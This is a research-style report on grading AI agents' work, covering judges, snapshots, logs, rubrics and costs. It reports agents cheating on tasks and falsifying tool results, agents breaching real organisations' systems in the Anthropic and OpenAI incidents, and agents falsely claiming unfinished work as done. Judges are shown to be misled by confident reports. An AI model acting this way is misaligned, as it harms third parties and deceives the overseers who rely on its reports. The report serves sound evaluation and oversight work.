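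Extracted source code is harder to find, because the agent may extract it in a single step that only reads a file, and an expert who sampled only the risky steps would miss it. Software could instead list every file the agent opened outside the task's folder. An expert who found such a step would know that the agent had seen the answer. To learn whether agents depend on such answers, she would have to replace them with wrong ones and rerun the tasks, as Luo and Peng did. This measures the average effect over many attempts, but it can't prove what caused a particular success, and it requires an environment that can be restored.

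### Other tasks and newer models

None of these studies gives a rate that an evaluator can apply to another kind of work. Luo and Peng say their rate doesn't estimate how often agents find answers in practice, because they planted the answers themselves. The three models they tested were small and dated from 2024, and each attempt had at most eight steps. Cao and colleagues' agents worked under detailed policies, with customers who often pressed them to make exceptions, so they had more rules to break than an agent that converts files.

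Longer episodes give an agent more chances to break a rule. If an agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule at each step, independently of the other steps, about 2 per cent of 23-step episodes would contain a violation, compared with 33 per cent of 400-step episodes.

Newer, stronger models don't necessarily break fewer rules. Of Cao and colleagues' three agents, GPT-5 had the best benchmark scores and the lowest share of corrupt successes, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a later and stronger model from the same company, set METR's record for detected cheating. The two tests measure different things, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often a model cheats. Even a sharp fall in detected cheating wouldn't prove that models were cheating less, because, as METR warns, a future model might have learned to avoid detection.

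To know the rate for her own agent, an evaluator therefore has to measure it on her own tasks. If she fully investigates 40 randomly chosen successes and finds violations in about a quarter of them, her margin of error is roughly 13 percentage points. That estimate is imprecise, but it would clearly show that violations aren't rare.

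## Which methods reveal damage the agent did not report

Unreported damage is harder to find than a shortcut because an expert looking for a shortcut knows which result to doubt. The damage can be anywhere the agent had access, and it may have nothing to do with the task. If an agent migrates a database and also deletes a backup folder, the migrated database will not show the deletion, so the expert has to look where the deletion left a trace.

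### Where damage leaves a trace

The table shows where a grader can usually expect to find each kind of damage.

| Kind of damage | End product | Final state | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | Usually nothing | A gap, visible only to someone with an earlier copy or list | The command, but often not what it deleted |
| Changed permissions | Nothing | The new setting, suspicious only to someone who knows the old one | The command, unless a script made the change |
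| Leaked information | Nothing, unless the product itself contains it | Often nothing, because the original is still in place | The step that sent it, but perhaps not who could read it |
| Messages sent | Nothing | A copy in the sent folder, if the service keeps one | The text and the address |
| Acts on outside systems | Nothing | A change in somebody else's system | The request and the reply |
| Harm later undone | Nothing | Nothing | Both the harmful step and the repair |
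| Work claimed but not done | A false statement in the closing report | The expected change is missing | No step that makes the change, or one that failed |

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, cites an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed (ASD, 2026). The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The user's end product was a booked class, and the other customer's lost place was in the gym's database, which the user had no reason or means to inspect.

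The case for keeping a record is clearest when an agent does something harmful and later reverses it. Suppose the migration agent makes the customer files public at step 120 so that a tool can read them, then restores the old setting at step 180. The final permissions are correct, but anyone could have copied the files in between. The record shows how long the files were public, but only the server's access log would show whether anyone copied them.

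Some damage leaves no usable trace in any of the three places, for example when the log contains only the name of a script that deleted files and nobody kept a list of the files from before it ran.

### Two breaches that reviews of old records uncovered

When the damage is in another organisation's systems, the developer can't inspect the final state and has to rely on its own records. Two disclosures in 2026 show how long those records can go unread.

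After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models mostly mistook these systems for part of the exercise. The earliest incidents dated from April, but the reviewers found all three incidents within two days of starting the review. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

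An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when it entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, dates the breach to 19 June. OpenAI found it on 11 August in a review of old runs begun after the Hugging Face attack, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI e-mailed the responsible agency on 10 September. The government's own systems had not detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister wanted the investigation to examine why.

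Record review revealed the harm in both cases, but only after another incident had given the developers a reason to look. The developers also had to target their search, because a random sample of 1,000 of Anthropic's runs would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six.

A record can reveal harm before anyone knows its full extent. OpenAI wrote in its e-mail that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes a later statement in which OpenAI lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The model had also written files to the server. The agency could have found those files by inspecting its own system, but OpenAI could know of them only from the record.

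### Agents that claim work they have not done

An agent can also do harm by reporting an unfinished job as finished. Advani (2026) calls this *false success* in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. For example, a customer who believes a refund is on its way won't ask again. Cao and colleagues studied the reverse, corrupt successes, in which the database was right but the agent had broken a rule.

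Advani collected 9,876 episodes by eight models on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, and compared the agents' claims with the benchmark's check of the final state. For each failed episode, a program searched the closing message for phrases in which the agent claimed completion, such as "successfully", and for phrases in which it admitted failure or handed over to a person. Human reviewers agreed with the program on 91.5 per cent of a sample of 200.

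| Tasks | Failed episodes | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telephone company | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In total, the agents falsely claimed success 616 times and actually succeeded 8,146 times. If they also claimed success every time they succeeded, about 7 per cent of their claims were false. The share of failures that an agent presented as successes ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The rate for the telephone company may be low because the simulated customers could check the result themselves. But Advani had only one set of tasks of this kind, with 15 false successes, and doesn't claim to have shown the cause.

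On AppWorld, a set of tasks with personal apps such as e-mail and payments, agents report success or failure in a database field. Advani found that they reported success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed episodes (75.8 per cent). This is not a general rate of false claims, because the models were older ones such as GPT-4o and Advani included only episodes with an explicit report from two types of agent that sometimes admit failure.

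### Why the judges believed them

Advani then tested whether five model judges could detect false successes on τ²-bench from the record. The score is again the chance that a judge ranks a random pair correctly, here one false and one real success, so guessing gives 0.5. The best score across all five judges and five prompts was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving that judge the full task specification, including requirements the agent never saw, didn't help. All five judges are older models, and current ones may do better.

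Advani's explanation is that confident wording misleads the judges. Three judges rated confidently worded episodes 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than episodes in which the agent admitted failure. Some gap is reasonable because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure, so deleting the closing message is a better test. Deleting it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.576 to 0.640 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.521, but slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. The wording probably misled some judges, but they were still poor at the task without it.

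Every episode in the AppWorld test had failed, and only some of the agents admitted it. A perfect judge of completion would reject all the episodes with equal confidence and score 0.5. The judges' scores of at most 0.54 therefore don't show that they are bad at judging completion, though Advani treats the scores as further evidence against them.

A much simpler program did better on τ²-bench. It counts the words and pairs of words in an episode, gives more weight to those that are rare in other episodes, and learns from labelled examples which ones accompany false success. It scored about 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. Reviewers who read the 10 per cent of episodes it ranks as most suspicious catch 72 per cent of the false successes, compared with 13 per cent using the best judge.

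The 72 per cent is too high for a score of 0.83. It probably comes from an easier test, on which the program scored 0.94 after training on other episodes of the same tasks. The published figures imply that false successes made up nearly half of the judge's test set but only 7 per cent of the program's. Adjusting for this raises the judge's result only to about 15 per cent, so the program still has a large lead, at least on tasks it was trained on. But half of the program's alarms are false, and its score falls to about 0.67 when it is trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse.

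The program can help an operator decide which of several thousand conversations to read. For a single refund, looking it up in the database is simpler and more reliable. Advani also recommends direct checks of the environment when the stakes are high.

### Comparing snapshots from before and after

The expert can easily look up a refund because she knows what should be there. To find damage she doesn't expect, she needs to know everything that changed. Software can list every file before the agent starts and again when it stops, recording each file's permissions and a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if they do. Comparing the two lists shows which files have disappeared, which are new, and which have different contents or permissions. The same method works for the rows of a database.

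Suppose this comparison finds 1,240 differences after the migration. The software sets aside 900 in the new database's folder and 300 temporary files, leaving 40 for the expert to read, including the missing backups and the altered validation script. A gate for forbidden acts would catch these harms only if somebody had named them in advance, but here the expert only has to recognise them in a short list. She can still miss damage among the changes the software set aside.

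A comparison of two snapshots shows only the net change, so it can't reveal harm that the agent later undid. It also doesn't show who made a change. If customers update their details during the migration, their edits will appear alongside the agent's. The comparison covers only the systems and properties that the snapshots record. Snapshots that record file hashes but not permissions, for example, would look the same after the agent had made a private file public.

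HarnessAudit, by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), combines snapshots with logs that the agent can't alter. Instead of relying on the agents' reports, the software around the agent records every tool call, every access to a file or database record, and every message between agents. This protects against the falsified tool results that METR found in some of the Hugging Face records, as long as the agent can't reach the logging software. The method takes more work to set up, because every service the agent uses has to go through that software.

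Liu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 210 tasks in simulated workplaces, including finance, healthcare and law. With the same software, Claude Opus 4.6 earned a larger share of the points for completing tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.74 against 0.56) but scored lower on staying within its permissions (0.34 against 0.77). Agents that took more actions committed more violations.

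The most common weakness was access to files and records outside the task. Reading a record doesn't change it, so snapshots from before and after would match, and only the access log would reveal the violation. Liu and colleagues also count unnecessary tool use as a violation and place tempting forbidden records near the permitted ones, so their scores measure how carefully an agent keeps to its permissions more than how much damage it does.

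### A judge of the record and a judge of the final state

HarnessAudit pools its evidence to grade the agents. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) instead compares what model judges could find with different evidence. All the judges used the same model and the same definitions of harm. One read the instruction, the agent's tool calls and its final message. Another had tools for inspecting the environment without changing it, but could not see the record or the final message. A third had the first judge's evidence and the second judge's tools.

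The episodes came from three sets. In two of them, agents carried out harmful tasks on a file system or in a web browser, and a separate check established whether the harm happened. The third, OS-Harm, has 150 episodes of desktop work that people labelled as harmful or harmless. The table covers the harmful episodes on which the first two judges both gave a verdict.

| Episodes | Harms | Found by both judges | Only by the state judge | Only by the record judge | By neither |
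|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

The record judge found 60 per cent of the harms and the state judge found 78 per cent. Rejecting an episode when either judge reported harm would catch 86 per cent of them.

Many of the harms that only the state judge found looked routine in the record. In one, the agent saved a false payment card in place of the user's. The record shows that the agent saved a card, but not that the card replaced a different one. In 8 of the 10 harms that only the record judge found, the agent complied with a harmful instruction without changing anything. A judge who sees only the final state can't tell such an attempt from an episode in which nothing happened.

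One of the harms that both the state judge and the record judge missed was a deletion. The state judge had no snapshot from before the episode, so it could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. The record judge had the deletion command in its evidence but did not report it as harm. Model judges tested for *AgentHorizon* were also poor at noticing side effects. The judge with both kinds of evidence did report the deletion.

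The comparison is probably biased toward the state judge on the first two sets. The record judge read the record only once, while the state judge could investigate at length, so part of the state judge's advantage may come from the extra work. The table also leaves out the 26 of 75 browser episodes on which the state judge gave no verdict. On OS-Harm the comparison is biased toward the record judge, because the human annotators had labelled the episodes from the records.

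The labels also make the count of false alarms uncertain. Among 86 OS-Harm episodes labeled harmless, the record judge raised 6 false alarms and the state judge raised 14. Rejecting an episode whenever either judge objected would produce 15. Some of the state judge's alarms may be real damage that the annotators could not see in the record, but nobody has checked.

### Giving one judge both kinds of evidence

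The judge given everything found slightly fewer harms than the other two combined. It found 91 per cent of the harms on the file system, 91 per cent in the browser and 69 per cent on OS-Harm, compared with 93, 95 and 77 per cent for the pair. The differences in the first two sets are only one or two episodes.

Setia and colleagues think the judge investigates less once it has an account of what happened. On the same OS-Harm episodes, it used its tools 12.6 times on average, compared with 24.1 times for the judge without the record. The record may also have shown it where to look, so fewer tool calls don't necessarily mean a worse investigation. They also write that the judge with the record missed more harms than the state judge. By their figures, this is true only in the browser, and it found slightly more on the other two sets.

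A further experiment tested whether the agent's account can mislead a judge. On two tasks, the researchers kept the harmful command and its result the same but changed the instructions' description of the job and the report they asked for. When the agent had to confirm that it had complied, the record judge found the harm in 4 of 6 episodes. When the instructions also described the work as authorised, it found the harm in only 1 of 6. The state judge found it in all 6 under both sets of instructions. Six episodes are too few to rule out chance, but the result fits Advani's finding that judges trust confident reports.

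### What a complete record leaves out

The two judges' different mistakes partly reflect the limits of these particular models, but better models could not remove the difference entirely. Let x_t be the full condition of the environment after step t, a_t the agent's action, and e_t anything else that happens during the step, such as a colleague editing a file. Then

x_t = F(x_{t−1}, a_t, e_t),

where F stands for the behaviour of all the software involved. The agent doesn't see x_t. It sees only a part of it, o_t, such as the few words that a command returns.

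The record contains the actions a_t and the observations o_t. To work out the final state x_T from them, a reader would also need to know the starting state, every outside event and exactly how each program behaves. Readers rarely know all of this, so reading the whole record may not reveal everything that inspecting the final state would. Inspecting the final state can't replace reading the record either, because many different sequences of actions lead to the same x_T.

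An expert who reads all 400 steps of the migration could therefore miss damage that no tool's output displayed. If the new system truncated long addresses without reporting an error when the agent loaded them, every step would look correct. The expert would find the fault only by comparing the addresses in the two databases.

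## Whether graders judge better when they see more

More evidence should make a grader more accurate, but a long record may make the few steps that matter hard to find. An expert who reads the whole record can miss damage shown in a tool's output if it takes up one line among thousands.

Studies of this question often fail to separate three variables: how much of the record the grader sees, how that part is selected, and whether the grader gives one overall verdict or answers many small questions. For example, a grader may do worse with more screenshots because the software shrank them all to fit.

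### Successes that judges miss in long records

AgentRewardBench, which Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues published in 2025, tests model judges on 1,302 episodes of agents using web browsers. *AgentHorizon*, a later benchmark that Lù also led, reports that every judge tested had a precision below 70 per cent. Precision is the share of accepted episodes that are actually good, so each judge should have rejected more than 3 in 10 of the episodes it accepted.

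Ameur and colleagues cite a later analysis that splits these records into thirds by length and gives the share of successful episodes that three judges recognised. AER is a judge from earlier research.

| Judge | Shortest third | Longest third |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 84% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 48% |

On the longest records, the judges missed between half and four fifths of the successes. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they don't claim that length caused the drop. The longest third includes episodes that reached the step limit. An agent that finishes its task and then keeps clicking until the limit may leave an unrelated page on the screen, which would mislead a judge regardless of how many steps came before.

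The judges may also have seen too little of the long records. According to *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), AgentRewardBench's judges work from the final state of the browser, and only some also receive the agent's thoughts and actions. One final page is likely to show less of a longer episode.

### The last screen or every screen

Wang, Gu and colleagues tested six judging methods on 931 episodes of agents using Android phones, with five language models as the judge. Comparing two of the methods shows roughly how judging changes with more evidence. One gives the judge the last screenshot and a list of the elements on that screen. The other gives it every screenshot, with marks where the agent tapped. The shares of failed episodes below are calculated from the published figures.

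| Model | Successes accepted, last screen | Successes accepted, all screens | Failures rejected, last screen | Failures rejected, all screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 62% | 96% | 93% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 93% | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 79% | 89% | 92% |
| GLM-4.6V | 71% | 85% | 87% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83% | 98% | 80% | 60% |

All five models correctly passed more of the successful episodes when given every screenshot. Only two caught more of the failures, and Qwen caught far fewer. The methods also use different instructions, so the number of screenshots may not explain the whole difference.

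The hardest cases suggest how this happens. Wang and colleagues examined episodes that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, most of these errors were successes marked as failures, most commonly because the judge relied on the final screen and overlooked that the agent had finished earlier. With Qwen, 71 of 78 errors were failures marked as successes. The judge often accepted partial work or ignored a condition, such as the word "nearest" in a request for the nearest car park. Such a judge may find more signs of progress in a longer record and mistake them for success.

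### More screenshots or sharper ones

Wang and colleagues also varied the maximum number of screenshots while keeping the total image data roughly constant. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, accuracy was 91.2 per cent with up to 16 screenshots at a quarter of the original resolution, 90.6 per cent with up to 48 at a sixteenth, and 86.6 per cent with up to 192 at a sixty-fourth.

They conclude that a few sharp screenshots are better than many blurred ones. But only 12 of the 931 records had more than 48 screenshots, so raising the limit from 48 to 192 gave the judge almost nothing more to see. The drop in accuracy therefore mainly reflects the blurring.

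The method of choosing screenshots made little difference. With a limit of 8, evenly spaced screenshots gave 89.6 per cent accuracy, and screenshots chosen around important actions, such as typing or switching apps, gave 89.3 per cent. For short phone tasks, a few evenly spaced screenshots are evidently enough. In a record of 400 steps, 8 screenshots would cover only one step in fifty, so the judge could easily miss the step that mattered.

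### Letting the judge choose what to open

*AgentHorizon* tests judges on longer records, with a median of 121 steps and a maximum of 358. To build it, professional annotators wrote pairs of instructions that differed in one important requirement, and recorded themselves carrying out each. A recording is a candidate success when paired with its own instruction and a failure when paired with the other, even though the person worked competently throughout. In one such failure, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows somebody drawing a pentagon, recolouring it and exporting the logo.

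This design forces a judge to compare the record with the instruction. When Qwen 3.6 27B didn't see the instruction, it accepted about 99 per cent of the records, good and bad alike.

Some judges received all the screenshots and actions in a single request, while others had tools to search the list of actions and open individual screenshots. The table covers the eight models tested both ways on the 528 hardest items. The last column gives the average number of screenshots each model opened with tools across the whole benchmark.

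| Model | Good accepted, single request | Good accepted, tools | Faulty rejected, single request | Faulty rejected, tools | Screenshots opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 72% | 81% | 90% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 66% | 85% | 90% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 86% | 67% | 47% | 71% | 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 94% | 75% | 62% | 65% | 6 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 95% | 77% | 44% | 52% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 65% | 59% | 43% | 46% | 4 |
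| Gemma 4 31B | 63% | 62% | 57% | 32% | 1 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 45% | 71% | 49% | 28% | 1 |

GPT-5.5 judged both good and faulty records more accurately with tools, although it opened only about a tenth of the screenshots. Most of the other models got better at judging one kind of record and worse at the other. Six of the eight caught more faulty records with tools, but six also accepted fewer good ones. The two Gemma models opened about one screenshot per record and caught far fewer faults than when they were given the whole record. A judge that chooses its own evidence can do well with a small part of the record, but only if it searches thoroughly enough.

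The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because in the single request the researchers shrank every screenshot to 512 by 332 pixels and, for some models, combined four into one image. The software that provides the tools also affects the score. Guessing would average 50 per cent over good and faulty records, and Qwen 3.6 27B averaged 71.6 per cent in one program and 51.2 per cent in another.

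The scores are low partly because the researchers chose the hard items from those that three other models often misjudged. On the 683 easier items, GPT-5.5 with tools averaged 92.6 per cent. The hard records were only slightly longer than the easy ones, with medians of 122 and 118 steps. Within this range, the difficulty seems to come mostly from how subtle the fault is.

A judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot accepted 41 per cent of the good records and 43 per cent of the faulty ones, so the screenshot did not help it tell them apart here. This result doesn't count against inspecting the end product, because the final screenshot may instead show a different window or a message that the file has been saved. A grader who opened the exported logo would see the pentagon at once.

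### Side effects under the wrong name

*AgentHorizon* also asks each judge what kind of mistake it found. One kind is a *bad side effect*, where the person achieved the goal but also did something harmful or risky that nobody had requested. In one recording, for example, the person posts a status update to a company-wide channel, which the paired instruction didn't call for. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the record and GPT-5.5 rejected it.

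The judges with tools correctly identified between 0 and 24.1 per cent of the side effects, and GPT-5.5 did best. A judge scores only if it both rejects the record and chooses the right label, so a low score doesn't mean that it accepted the other records. On the hard items, GPT-5.5 accepted about 30 of 301 faulty records. Even if all 30 contained side effects, it rejected at least 77 of the 107 records that did (72 per cent). It often mislabelled the side effect as a misunderstanding or a failure to do the task.

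The label matters when somebody has to repair the damage, but not when the only decision is whether to accept or reject. A misunderstood instruction may need only a small edit, while a message to the whole staff may need an apology.

### Turning the screenshots into text first

Software can also prepare the evidence before the judge reaches a verdict. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 220 tasks on live English and Korean websites and checked whether the pages each agent had seen supported its answer. A user asked one agent what the health website WebMD had published on burnout. The agent replied that WebMD recognises burnout as a medical condition, but it had seen only a page of loosely related search results, such as "Diabetes Burnout".

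A grader who reads only the answer can't tell whether the agent saw the evidence needed to support it. Gemini's browsing agent succeeded on 83.2 per cent of the tasks when judged by its answers, but it had seen the necessary evidence and claimed nothing beyond it on only 48.6 per cent.

To grade the records, a model judge first lists the text and visual details in the screenshots. It then finds the items on the list that match the agent's claims and the facts the agent needed to check, and decides whether those items are sufficient. Nam and colleagues compared this method with giving the same model the screenshots directly. The table shows how often the judge agreed with people.

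| What the judge received | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of extracted evidence | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, reduced in size | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Groups of eight screenshots, with recognised text | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Groups of eight screenshots only | 63% | 58% | 58% |

The form of the evidence mattered far more than the length of the record. The list contains nothing that wasn't in the screenshots, so the gain probably comes from separating reading from judging. The main comparison with people covered 126 episodes. If the table uses the same ones, each column has about 40, and the rise from 89 to 97 per cent amounts to three or four episodes. The list's advantage over raw screenshots is large in every column.

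Extraction has its own risk, because the judge can't use anything the list leaves out. In one episode, a product photo confirmed the agent's claim, but the list omitted the visual details, so the judge rejected the claim. A similar list for the migration might record that the agent edited a script, but not what the edit did. A grader who works from extracted evidence should be able to return to the original steps.

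### Keeping the best result from any step

Another way to deal with a long record is to grade it in parts and combine the results. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) compared this with grading the whole record at once, for phone tasks of up to 50 steps. Each task has a rubric with an average of 8.4 criteria. In the first method, a model judge saw every screenshot and action together and marked each criterion as met or not. In the second, the same model looked at one step at a time, and a criterion counted as met if the judge thought it was met at any step. Annotators marked the same 1,094 criteria across 128 episodes.

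| | Whole record together | Best result from any step |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria wrongly credited | 79 | 188 |
| Criteria wrongly denied | 69 | about 20 |
| Cohen's kappa with people, criteria | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Cohen's kappa with people, task success | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The figure of about 20 follows from the published accuracy. People judged about a third of the criteria, roughly 360, to be unmet. The step-by-step judge marked more than half of these as met, while the judge with the whole record marked about a fifth as met.

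Taking the best result inflates scores because each step gives the judge another chance to be wrong in the agent's favour. If the judge wrongly credits an unmet criterion with probability q at each step, and its errors are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in T steps is

1 − (1 − q)^T.

The agent in these episodes averaged about 34 steps. If a judge had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly crediting an unmet criterion at each step, and its errors were independent, it would credit half of the unmet criteria over 34 steps and nearly all of them over 400. Real errors are not independent, since a misleading screen that stays open for ten steps may cause the same error ten times, so the share of criteria wrongly credited grows more slowly than this.

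Taking the best result, like awarding milestones during an episode, also credits work that the agent later undid. The judge with the whole record can see that the agent undid it.

By the same arithmetic, a judge that rejects an episode if any step seems bad, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good steps, would reject 98 per cent of faultless 400-step episodes. A grader who works in parts should therefore read the steps around a flagged one before deciding.

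The step-by-step judge in *iOSWorld* also read the agent's reasoning, which the other judge did not. This may have led the step-by-step judge to count a criterion as met, so some of the 188 errors may come from the agent's explanations and not from the method of combining results.

Asking smaller questions helped in *Odysseys*, but it doesn't guarantee better answers either. One method Wang, Gu and colleagues tested breaks the task into subgoals and searches groups of screenshots for each. Its accuracy was between 78 and 84 per cent, depending on the model, while a simple judge that gave one verdict on up to 48 screenshots scored between 85 and 91 per cent. A model wrote the subgoals, whereas a researcher had verified the rubric items in *Odysseys*.

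### How well people judge long records

People mostly agree about short records. Nine graduate students labelled the phone episodes for Wang, Gu and colleagues, and any two of them gave the same verdict 88.4 per cent of the time. The researchers also report 89.3 per cent agreement among AgentRewardBench's experts, on one part of that benchmark.

Two people can agree because they have missed the same fault, so it helps to compare them with a grader that uses different evidence. For 205 of the phone episodes, a program had inspected the phone's final state. Its verdict matched the students' 94.6 per cent of the time, so they disagreed on about 11 episodes. Wang and colleagues don't establish which was right in those episodes. They treat the students' labels as correct when they test judges and the program's verdicts as correct when they test trained agents.

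*AgentHorizon* gives a better idea of how hard longer records are for people. Its annotators made 850 recordings in which they were supposed to follow their own instructions exactly. Reviewers accepted 523 as clear successes and excluded 327, or 38 per cent, because of doubts they could not resolve. Either skilled people often make mistakes in tasks of about 120 steps, or reviewers often can't tell from screenshots and actions whether such a task was done correctly. The researchers didn't measure how often independent reviewers agreed, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

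The annotators for *iOSWorld* each graded different episodes, so their agreement with one another is also unknown. The judge's kappa with individual annotators ranged from 0.64 to 0.92, which may be because some annotators were more careful or had easier episodes.

None of these benchmarks measures whether people miss more faults as they tire, or whether they read less critically when they know that the tests passed. Expectations could also make reviewers too ready to find faults. Nam and colleagues asked three people to review 27 episodes in which the judge had found necessary evidence missing, and all three confirmed this in 25. But the set contained no episodes that the judge had cleared, so a reviewer who noticed this might have expected to find something missing each time. Mixing in cleared episodes would have prevented this.

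The benchmarks also don't compare how the same experts grade when they see end products, segments or whole records. *AgentHorizon*'s swapped instructions would suit this comparison, because the researchers know in advance how each request differs from what the person did. They could give each expert a mix of good and faulty episodes and randomly choose, for each episode, whether she sees the finished file, a few segments or the whole record. No expert should grade the same episode twice, because she would remember the fault.

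## What each method costs and what its errors cost

Even if a grader judges better with more evidence, the improvement may not be worth the extra time. An evaluator has to compare the work of preparing and using a method with the losses from its mistakes. Expert hours are a convenient unit for this, and money can be converted into them. *GDPval* values an average review of 109 minutes at $86, or about $47 an hour. The best judge in Wang and colleagues' *OSWorld-Pro* costs 82 cents per task, which at that rate would buy about one minute of an expert's time.

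### Preparing tests, milestones and rubrics

An expert can read a record or inspect a product with almost no preparation. Tests, milestones and rubrics need far more. The maintainers who wrote the tasks in Lu and colleagues' FrontierCode spent over 40 hours on each of the 150. For each task, the author had to try to pass with a deliberately lazy or wrong solution, then write a valid solution unlike the original to see whether the rubric rejected it. The author also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that their scores spread out. Most tasks went back for revision several times.

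The time per task varies widely between benchmarks, partly because the published figures cover different work. For *ProfBench* (2025), a set of 80 professional tasks, an expert spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, which included inventing it, writing 15 to 60 criteria and marking models' responses. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of agents that search the web, took at least 1,000 hours for 130 tasks, or about 8 hours each, including the search for suitable tasks. The *PaperBench* rubrics average 416 criteria and took several weeks per research paper.

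Language models can do much of the preparation, but people may still have to correct it. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, models drafted the rubrics and six experts helped revise them. Developing the rubrics still took about 150 hours of human work.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) removed people from the process. An agent explores a software project as it was before the fix and writes a weighted list of criteria. A model judge then marks each patch, seeing only the problem, the criteria and the changed lines. Writing the list cost a median of 25 cents per task and judging a patch cost half a cent, so judging costs more than writing the list only after 50 patches. On SWE-bench Verified, a patch that passed the hidden tests scored higher than one that failed on the same task about 83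 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

These prices exclude the cost of finding a good prompt, which relied on test results that other people had already paid for. The judge also can't determine from the changed lines whether the agent copied the solution or deleted a backup. But a rubric costs only 25 cents, so a company can afford one even for a job it will do only once.

In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also automated test writing, because 57.9 per cent of the developers' own solutions in their public benchmark changed no test files. Their software turns records of people working with coding agents into tasks, and tries its new tests on deliberately broken solutions and on a blind attempt at the task. This raised the tests' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on good and bad solutions, by 7 to 9 percentage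 points. In an audit of tasks from a company's private records, the original developers endorsed over 94 per cent of the task descriptions and rubrics.

### Grading each episode

In *GDPval*, experts took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task. Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do the task, so reviewing the product took more than a quarter as long as making it.

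Detailed rubrics can make grading much slower. *PaperBench* divides its criteria until each one should take an expert less than 15 minutes to check. With 416 criteria per paper, grading one submission could still take up to 104 hours, and in trials it took tens of hours. The paper's model judge costs about $66 per submission, which would pay for 1.4 hours of expert grading at the hourly rate in *GDPval*.

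A higher price doesn't guarantee a better judge. The $66 judge scored 0.83 on F1, the measure used earlier for step labels, while another model cost $120 per submission and scored 0.73. RAND, a research organisation, reports that its best rubric-based judge did as well as a small pilot group of people and took several orders of magnitude less time and money. But those people weren't experts, so the result doesn't show that the judge could replace an expert.

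The next table compares grading times for repeated attempts at the invented migration, assuming that writing the 8 milestones takes 10 hours and that writing them and turning them into scripts takes 40 hours in total. The scripts then cost almost nothing to run. The table allows 200 hours for measuring a model judge's errors, because experts would have to read about 30 records in full. After that, the judge costs the equivalent of 8 minutes per record, because each record has 400 steps, about seven times the average in *OSWorld-Pro*.

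| Method | 1 episode | 10 episodes | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert inspects the product | 0.5 hours | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Expert reads 40 random steps | 0.7 | 7 | 67 | 667 |
| Expert checks the milestones | 11 | 17 | 77 | 677 |
| Scripts check the milestones | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Model judge reads the record | 200 | 201 | 213 | 333 |
| Expert reads the record | 7 | 67 | 667 | 6,667 |

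For a single migration, reading the whole record takes less time than writing the milestones. After 6 episodes, however, the scripts take less total time than reading records, and after 80 they take less than inspecting products. The model judge needs 31 episodes to take less total time than an expert who reads everything, and about 545 to take less than one who inspects only the product.

For tests and milestones, only attempts at the same task count towards these totals. A company that migrates 100 very different databases may have to write 100 sets of milestones. It could use one model judge for all of them, but error rates measured on one kind of record might not hold for another.

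### Adding the cost of mistakes

*GDPval* offers a simple model of a professional who lets an AI model try a task, reviews the result and does the task herself if the result isn't good enough. Her expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H,

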